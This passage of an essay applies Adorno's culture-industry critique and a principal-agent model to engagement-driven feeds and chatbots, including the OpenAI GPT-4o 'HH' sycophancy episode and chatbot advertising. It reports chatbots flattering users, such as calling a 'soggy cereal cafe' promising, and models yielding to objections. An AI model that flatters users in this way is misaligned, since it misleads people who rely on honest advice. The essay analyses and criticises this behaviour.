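Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by how their ratings had changed over the month. Liking and wanting rose together for 45.2% and fell together for 18.1%. Another 13.8% came to like the chatbot more without wanting it more, and 23.0% came to want it more while liking it less. This last group included users of both warm and cold versions. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would come to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

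The measure of wanting is less convincing than the measure of liking. The study measured wanting by how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended, and most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. People can feel sad on the last day of an evening class that they no longer enjoy. Participants also talked when they were told to, so the study didn't measure how often they would have returned by choice.

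The warm versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health after a month. Loneliness may even get worse with companion use, according to a 12-month study described in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). That study did not assign people to use chatbots, so other changes in their lives could explain the link.

One result goes against the claim that people see through what they use. Most participants still regarded the chatbot as more of a tool than a friend, but those with warm versions placed it about 14 points closer to "friend" than those with cold versions did. They were also about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. The trial provides evidence that people can want something they enjoy less, but not that they keep using something they have seen through.

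### Needs that people might disown

Herbert Marcuse, a colleague of Horkheimer and Adorno at the Institute, developed the strongest version of the idea that people can want the wrong things. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) he called needs "false" if powerful social interests impose them on people in ways that keep those people subordinate. Such needs, which may be very pleasant to satisfy, include the need to relax, have fun and consume as advertisements suggest. Marcuse agreed that people must decide for themselves which of their needs are false, but said their answers count only once they are free to give their own, a condition that lets a critic dismiss any unwelcome answer as unfree.

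A need's origin also seems a poor reason to call it false. Someone may have taken up swimming because of an advertisement and been grateful ever since. The philosopher Raymond Geuss, who examined these arguments in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), also ties real interests to free and informed judgement, but he is more careful about origins, which he thinks matter when people would give up a belief or a wish on learning how they came to have it. The swimmer can learn about the advertisement and keep swimming, but a student who learns that they want TikTok only because everyone else is afraid to leave might well stop wanting it.

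Nobody has full knowledge or perfect freedom, so researchers can't apply Geuss's standard directly, but they can remove one obstacle at a time and see whether people answer differently. Allcott's team let participants set limits a day ahead, when they were less tempted. Bursztyn's team removed the fear of being the only one to leave, and Kirk's team gave people a month's experience before asking again. In all three experiments some answers changed, and the new answers came from the users rather than from a philosopher.

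This method may not give a single answer. A student might want half an hour of TikTok a day while friends are on it and none once those friends leave. Experiments also can't remove the effects of upbringing, so even the best judgement they measure may differ from a person's real interests in Geuss's sense.

### Adorno and jazz

A critic who speaks for other people's real interests may just be describing his own tastes. Opponents have long accused Adorno of this elitism, and his writing on jazz is the hardest to defend. The culture industry chapter describes a jazz musician who can't play a simple Beethoven minuet without syncopating it, and who smiles condescendingly when asked to keep to the normal beat. Adorno and Horkheimer treat this as a trained reflex and don't consider that the musician might prefer the minuet that way.

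Andrae argues that Adorno took the commercial swing of white bandleaders for jazz as a whole. In 1936 Adorno had dismissed Black musicians' skin colour as a colouring effect, like the silver of the saxophone. Andrae calls this attitude racist, and points out that as many as seven members of Count Basie's band improvised together without written music. Many Black musicians were resisting the polished style that Adorno criticized. Andrae thinks Adorno's theory fits white swing well enough but is a "travesty" of Black jazz.

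Kellner's *T.W. Adorno and the Dialectics of Mass Culture* places the attack on jazz within Adorno's wider theory of music. Adorno measured popular music against the most difficult modern art, such as Schoenberg's music and Beckett's plays, and his work on American radio exposed him to some of its more commercial forms. He judged jazz from a poor sample and by a standard that made it hard to notice what the better musicians were doing, which helps to explain his mistake without excusing it.

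The accusation is less fair to the thesis as a whole. Adorno and Horkheimer wrote that light art is not in itself decadent, and Adorno criticized conservatives who blamed the masses for the decline of culture. In *Culture Industry Reconsidered* he replies that the industry helps turn people into masses and then despises them for it. He also argues that a product's importance in millions of lives does not make it good, which is correct even if the person saying it is a snob.

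But defending the public against the industry is different from finding out what the public thinks. Adorno changed his mind about the wedding after researchers asked people about it. He judged jazz only by his own listening, so nothing that Basie's musicians or listeners thought could have corrected him.

### What audiences do with the product

In the 1970s and 1980s, cultural studies researchers paid much more attention to audiences. In a 1973 paper on how people interpret television, Stuart Hall argued that viewers may accept the meaning a programme's makers intended, accept it in general while making exceptions for their own situation, or reject its terms altogether. Suppose a news presenter says that lower pay rises are in the national interest. A factory worker may agree and still be ready to strike for better pay. Another viewer may hear "class interest" whenever the presenter says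 "national interest".

For *Reading the Romance* (1984), Janice Radway talked to women in a Midwestern American town who read romance novels. Many of them valued the act of reading as much as the story, because they could pick up a book to show their families that they wanted to be left alone for a while. Radway took this account seriously, but she was also critical of the novels and worried that the pleasure of reading made it easier for these women to put up with marriages that were too demanding.

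Adorno came close to Hall's view in *Transparencies on Film*, an essay from the 1960s. He argued that a film's effect on people can differ from its intended effect, and wrote that the industry's ideology "contains the antidote to its own lie". A film may condemn wild parties, but the audience enjoys watching them more than hearing them condemned. He thought young couples in Germany, Prague and Rome had learned to kiss openly in the street from films that promoted Parisian romance.

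Active audiences are a good reason to doubt claims about what films or feeds make people believe. They are a weaker defence against the charge that people use a service more than they want to, because Hall's three kinds of viewer can all watch television for the same number of hours. On a social network, someone who watches a video only to mock it in the comments still adds to its watch time and comment count. Radway's work is more of a challenge to critics of engagement, who might have called her romance readers addicted based on hours alone and missed what the women got from reading.

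### Roles instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also deny that satisfying preferences is the right target. The usual approach, which they call "preferentist", assumes that preferences represent human values well enough, that rationality means satisfying them as fully as possible, and that AI systems should therefore serve the preferences of one or more people. They would instead judge a system by standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and have everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards.

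This approach works quite well for the flattering chatbots that users preferred even after eight rounds of conversation. We don't judge doctors by how much each patient enjoys agreeing with them. If a chatbot advises a user about a quarrel with a friend, the standard for advisers could require it to consider the absent friend, whatever the user would rather hear. The friend would also help set that standard.

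Adorno gives some reasons for caution. In *Free Time* he notes that sociologists borrowed the word "role" from the theatre, and argues that the life society imposes on people is neither what they are nor all that they could be. He was writing about people, and a chatbot has no other life it could be living, but his worry still applies to the negotiation because companies and users would come to it with unequal power and expectations that existing products have already shaped. A video feed also has no settled role. Users might call it entertainment, while advertisers and news publishers would see it differently.

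Adorno has no comparable procedure, and he never lists the real interests he appeals to. But *Culture Industry Reconsidered* contains a usable standard. He accuses the industry of hindering the development of "autonomous, independent individuals who judge and decide consciously for themselves", whom a democracy needs. Researchers could apply this standard without sharing his preference for Schoenberg over swing. They could check whether people who use a service for a year become better or worse at stopping when they had planned to, or at forming a view of a quarrel before they ask a chatbot.

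He also suggests judging products by their own promises. He writes in *Transparencies on Film* that every commercial film is only a preview of something it promises and will never deliver. For a companion chatbot, the test would be whether its users become less lonely, and the evidence so far is not encouraging. But a company could pass the test by promising less, since an app that claims only to fill an idle hour will usually do that.

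Adorno would need a view of what free time is for in order to object to that app, and the one he gives is largely autobiographical. He says in *Free Time* that he had no hobbies, because he took reading and music as seriously as his work, and that he was shocked when interviewers asked about them. He dismisses amateurs' poems and pictures as inferior to what others could produce, as if making them well were the only reason to make them. If everyone could have the freedom that only a few have had, he would picture it as being like his own life, though he admits that this life was a privilege and that the model would have to change under different conditions.

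## Whether the measure failed or the business succeeded

A company that cares only about revenue could build the same feed or chatbot as one that wants to serve its users but uses a poor measure of what is good for them, though only the second would have made a mistake.

### The audience as merchandise

In *Culture Industry Reconsidered*, Adorno writes that the culture industry's customer is "not its subject but its object". A shepherd looks after his sheep carefully but doesn't keep them for their sake. A studio could likewise study its audience closely, and often please it, without working on its behalf. Adorno adds that the industry exists in the "service" of third persons, though he says little about who these third persons are or what they buy.

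In a 1977 article, *Communications: Blindspot of Western Marxism*, the Canadian political economist Dallas Smythe asked what commodity commercial broadcasters produce. He answered that they produce audiences and sell them to advertisers, with ratings firms vouching for the size and type of each one. He called the programmes a "free lunch", like the food that saloons gave away to bring in drinkers. Smythe counted the Frankfurt School among the Marxists who had studied the media's messages and overlooked this trade.

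Morgan, in *Adorno and the political economy of communication*, argues that Adorno deserves a larger place in the study of who pays for culture and who profits from it. Adorno belonged to the first generation to see recording turn musical performances into something companies could copy and sell without limit. The commodity in that business is the song, whereas Smythe argues that a radio station gives the song away and sells its listeners to advertisers. His account fits radio and free video sites better than Hollywood, whose audiences bought tickets.

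If engagement is a proxy for revenue, a company has much less reason to think its measure has failed. The measure can still fail if bots make up part of the audience, but then the advertiser, not the company, has paid for a bad proxy.

Adorno thinks culture loses its independence "with or without the conscious will of those in control", so he isn't accusing executives of a plot. He also claims that the industry eventually no longer needs to pursue profit directly everywhere, because profit has become part of its ideology. This makes his explanation too hard to disprove, since it covers both what companies do for money and what they do when no money is at stake. A testable version would be that companies knowingly choose what makes more money over what is better for users, and would choose differently if something else made more money.

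### An agent with two clients

Economists call this kind of conflict a principal–agent problem. One party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who knows more about the work and has separate interests. Suppose an estate agent earns 2% of the sale price. Holding out for another £10,000 would bring the seller £9,800 but the agent only £200, so the agent may recommend the first decent offer.

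A company choosing between two versions of a chatbot faces a similar conflict:

payoff = E + λV

Here E is what the company earns from people's use, V is the benefit to users, and λ is how much a unit of that benefit matters to the company, whether because of its reputation, its conscience or the law. In this invented example, the flattering version earns more than the plain one but benefits users less.

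| Version | E | V | Payoff if λ = 0.2 | Payoff if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 12 | 2 | 12.4 | 14 |
| Plain | 10 | 6 | 11.2 | 16 |

The two versions tie when λ is 0.5. A company with a λ of 1 that can't measure V may choose by E alone and release the flattering version by mistake. It would switch if it had a good measure of V. A company with a λ of 0.2 would release the flattering version even if it knew exactly what the product did to people. Outsiders can't tell the two companies apart by looking at the product. They need to know what each company does once it learns about the harm.

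The principal-agent model captures the conflict of interest but leaves out part of what Adorno and Smythe meant. A house seller hires an estate agent, who then fails to serve the seller's interests. In Smythe's account, the advertiser is the one hiring, and the viewer is the product being sold. Economists can account for this by adding a second principal. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* uses much the same idea when it warns that in an exchange started by an advertiser, the AI would be working "at least in part, for someone else".

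Preference shift is harder to add to principal-agent models, which usually treat the principal's wishes as fixed and measure how well the agent serves them. An agent who can change those wishes could make the principal more satisfied without doing better work. The usual remedy, a contract that ties pay to results, also requires a principal who can recognize good results and bargain over them, whereas one user among a billion can only accept the terms or leave.

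### The update called HH

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential".

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules and whether users like them. For this update it added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the chatbot's memory and the freshness of its information. The company believes that these changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together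 weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Several small changes can together put a flattering answer ahead of a plain one, even if no single change would. Suppose a plain answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.4 points in favour of the flattering answer. The plain answer leads by 0.6 after one change and by 0.2 after two, but after all three the flattering answer leads by 0.2.

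Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests of skills such as maths and coding, and the results generally looked good. It also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and their patterns of use. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

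OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the chatbot's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch even when the user figures look good.

In OpenAI's account, this is a clear case of a failed proxy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, adds commercial background. The version, known inside the company as HH, stood out in the trial partly because people were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. OpenAI's post mentions "usage patterns" but not this result.

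OpenAI had been tracking such figures since early 2023, when it hired an audience measurement company that it later bought. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that the tracking was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure.

The two accounts also differ over the warnings. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both accounts could be accurate if the word never appeared in the formal test reports, but the employees' version makes the outcome much less surprising.

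People who return every day are more likely to subscribe, and having many of them helps persuade investors. The release therefore made commercial sense even without advertising, which ChatGPT didn't carry until February 2026. Smythe's account of selling audiences can't explain HH directly, though it might explain why a company would want a large audience to sell later.

OpenAI's later decisions are better evidence of its priorities, but that evidence is mixed. It withdrew HH quickly, but keeping it would also have been bad for business because vocal users hated it. Chief executive Sam Altman described the version OpenAI restored as too sycophantic as well. OpenAI kept that version because it didn't want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding, which is a trade-off, but not one between users' welfare and their attention.

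In August 2025 the company made GPT-5, a less validating model, the default, and some users complained that it was cold. A company with a λ of zero would have had little reason to do this unless it feared lawsuits or bad publicity. But in October Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman declared a "code red" and postponed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025).

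OpenAI seems to have cared about V, measured it badly and watched its usage figures closely. HH isn't quite a case of a company rejecting a better measure to avoid losing engagement. The testers' judgement was the better measure, but OpenAI says it overruled them because it trusted the users' response more. The Wall Street Journal's documents on Facebook come closer to showing such a case. Staff had found that removing an extra boost for posts likely to travel down long chains of reshares reduced false content. A 2020 memo recorded that Mark Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend the change widely, and that the company wouldn't do so if it reduced engagement much.

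### How chatbots earn money in 2026

OpenAI now shows ads to adults on ChatGPT's free tier and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States, but not on its more expensive plans. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it chooses ads by the topic of the conversation, the person's past chats and their responses to earlier ads, and that it gives advertisers only totals. By October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers, and over 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week.

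Advertising revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion in August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the company's chief financial officer put the rate at $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales of 30 November, up from $2 billion before the holidays. That is about $2.50 a year for each weekly user, compared with $96 from an American Go subscriber. The figure for people who see ads must be higher, since many users see none, and the holiday rate may not last. Even so, OpenAI probably gains much more when a free user subscribes than when that user sees ads for a year.

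Advertisers are also buying something more specific than Smythe's audiences. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a language model that interprets what a user intends over several messages and runs the auctions for ad space. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) lists tools that let advertisers trace whether an ad led to a purchase. Someone who spends two minutes asking which mattress to buy may be worth more to advertisers than someone who talks about loneliness for three hours, especially since OpenAI says it keeps ads out of emotionally vulnerable conversations. A company that sells chatbot ads this way has less reason than a video site to prolong every session, and more reason to welcome talk of shopping.

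Anthropic sells no ads. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from subscriptions and from metered use of its models. Both give the company some reason to encourage use. Metered customers pay more when they use the models more, though they can see the bill. Extra messages from a subscriber on a flat fee cost the company money, but a subscriber who loses interest will cancel. A company can therefore profit from a chatbot that people like too much even if it sells no ads.

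### Promises and evidence

In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promised that ads would not influence answers and stated, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." That statement does not cover return visits, and three months earlier Turley's memo had set a target for daily users. A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits may show that, but the people in Cheng's experiments were also more willing to return to a chatbot that flattered them.

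The promise about answers has some technical support. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a separate system for choosing ads, so a fault there doesn't delay the chatbot's reply. But this is the company's own account of how the finished product runs, and it doesn't show how much weight OpenAI gives return visits when deciding which model to release. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI named its reward signals but didn't give their weights, whereas X has published the weights used in its feed.

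Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would give a company a reason to optimize for time spent and return visits, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. In its example, a user has trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertisers would explore possible causes such as stress, while one with advertisers would also have to consider whether there was something to sell. The company says Claude will remain ad-free and that it will explain why openly if it needs to revisit this decision.

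The lack of advertising revenue in Anthropic's share filing is better evidence than the promise, because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors. The promise was also good marketing, and Anthropic made fun of chatbot ads in a Super Bowl commercial. However, the filing doesn't show what the company rewards in training.

Altman answered that Anthropic sells "an expensive product to rich people", as PPC Land reported, while OpenAI's ads pay for free access. He has a point, since a free chatbot with ads may be better for someone than no chatbot at all. OpenAI also lets free users turn the ads off if they accept fewer daily messages, so people who can't afford to pay can still avoid ads.

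### Flattery without advertisers

The security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *AI Chatbots and Trust* that nothing about the technology makes chatbots sycophantic, and that the cause is "corporate for-profit decisions". Yao's team found some support for the first claim, since models largely gave in to users' objections only after further training. But a company can train a model to flatter without meaning to profit from the flattery.

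Advertising can't be the general cause of sycophancy. The five sycophantic assistants in Sharma's 2023 study predate ads in ChatGPT, and they included Anthropic's Claude and Meta's downloadable Llama 2. Yao's models were also openly available. A downloaded model may still flatter someone who runs it at home, even though they see no ads and pay its maker no subscription.

This is weaker evidence against commercial motives in general. Companies release open models to win customers and prestige, and may choose between versions based on which answers people like. A cleaner test would compare the models that a charity and a company produced by training the same raw model on the same budget. After the GPT-4o update, experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was a concern across the industry and that fully addressing it would take substantial changes to how developers train models. That suggests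 a weakness in the training method used by companies with very different sources of income.

Public broadcasters offer another test, because they don't depend on selling attention the way YouTube does. In *Democratic Algorithms*, Poechhacker (2024) describes joining a German broadcaster's team in early 2016 to help build a video website with a recommender system. German public broadcasters must by law offer a broad range of information about politics, society and culture. Poechhacker thinks recommenders tend to work against this, because they select items for their similarity.

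The engineers had to adapt general techniques from computer science to the broadcaster's needs. A recommender can therefore tend towards sameness even if nobody hopes to profit from it. The legal duty still made the recommender a political and legal problem as well as a technical one. A commercial service might count a narrower selection as a success if people watched more, but this broadcaster was obliged to worry about it. To find out whether viewers benefit, researchers would have to compare the recommendations of public and commercial services with similar catalogues.

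### Better measures or different incentives

The earlier example shows why the diagnosis matters for reform. Suppose the company's λ is 0.2, so it prefers the flattering chatbot by 12.4 to 11.2. The table shows the effects of four changes, with invented sizes.

| Change | Payoff from flattering version | Payoff from plain version | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gets a perfect measure of V | 12.4 | 11.2 | Flattering |
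| A new way of charging cuts the flattering version's earnings to 10.5 | 10.9 | 11.2 | Plain |
| Courts make it pay 2 for the harm | 10.4 | 11.2 | Plain |
| New owners raise λ to 0.6 | 13.2 | 13.6 | Plain |

A better measure has no direct effect on this company, though it could help a court prove harm or a customer choose a competitor. If λ were 1, the measure would be enough. Replacing ads with subscriptions also works only if flattery earns less from subscribers, which is far from certain when people prefer the flattering answers.

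Regulators could make it harder for advertisers to influence answers. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* proposes regular independent audits of advertising systems, a ban on paid influence over responses, and strict separation between the teams that optimize ads and the teams that train the model. These rules would help people check OpenAI's promise about its answers, but they wouldn't have stopped HH, which no advertiser had influenced.

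Liability has advanced furthest against social media. On 25 March 2026, one day after a verdict in New Mexico, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The plaintiff, now a young woman, says she became addicted to their platforms. The jury held the companies liable for designing services to be addictive, and in June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). The award was $6 million, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

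Six million dollars is trivial for companies of this size. A settled rule that they must pay for addictive design would matter much more, since other plaintiffs could rely on it, but it could also do damage. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta "a terrible company" and still warns against celebrating without considering the consequences. A feed's design is hard to separate from the speech it arranges, and small forums can't afford lawyers like Meta's.

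European regulators can act before an injured user sues. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations broke the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Chatbot companies face lawsuits too, including five wrongful death suits against OpenAI by November 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

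A company's owners can also give it duties besides profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. This structure lets directors accept lower profits for the sake of users, but the duty to balance these interests doesn't specify when they should.

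OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, and a non-profit board still controlled it in April 2025, six months before it adopted a new for-profit structure. OpenAI released HH anyway because the people who tried it liked it.
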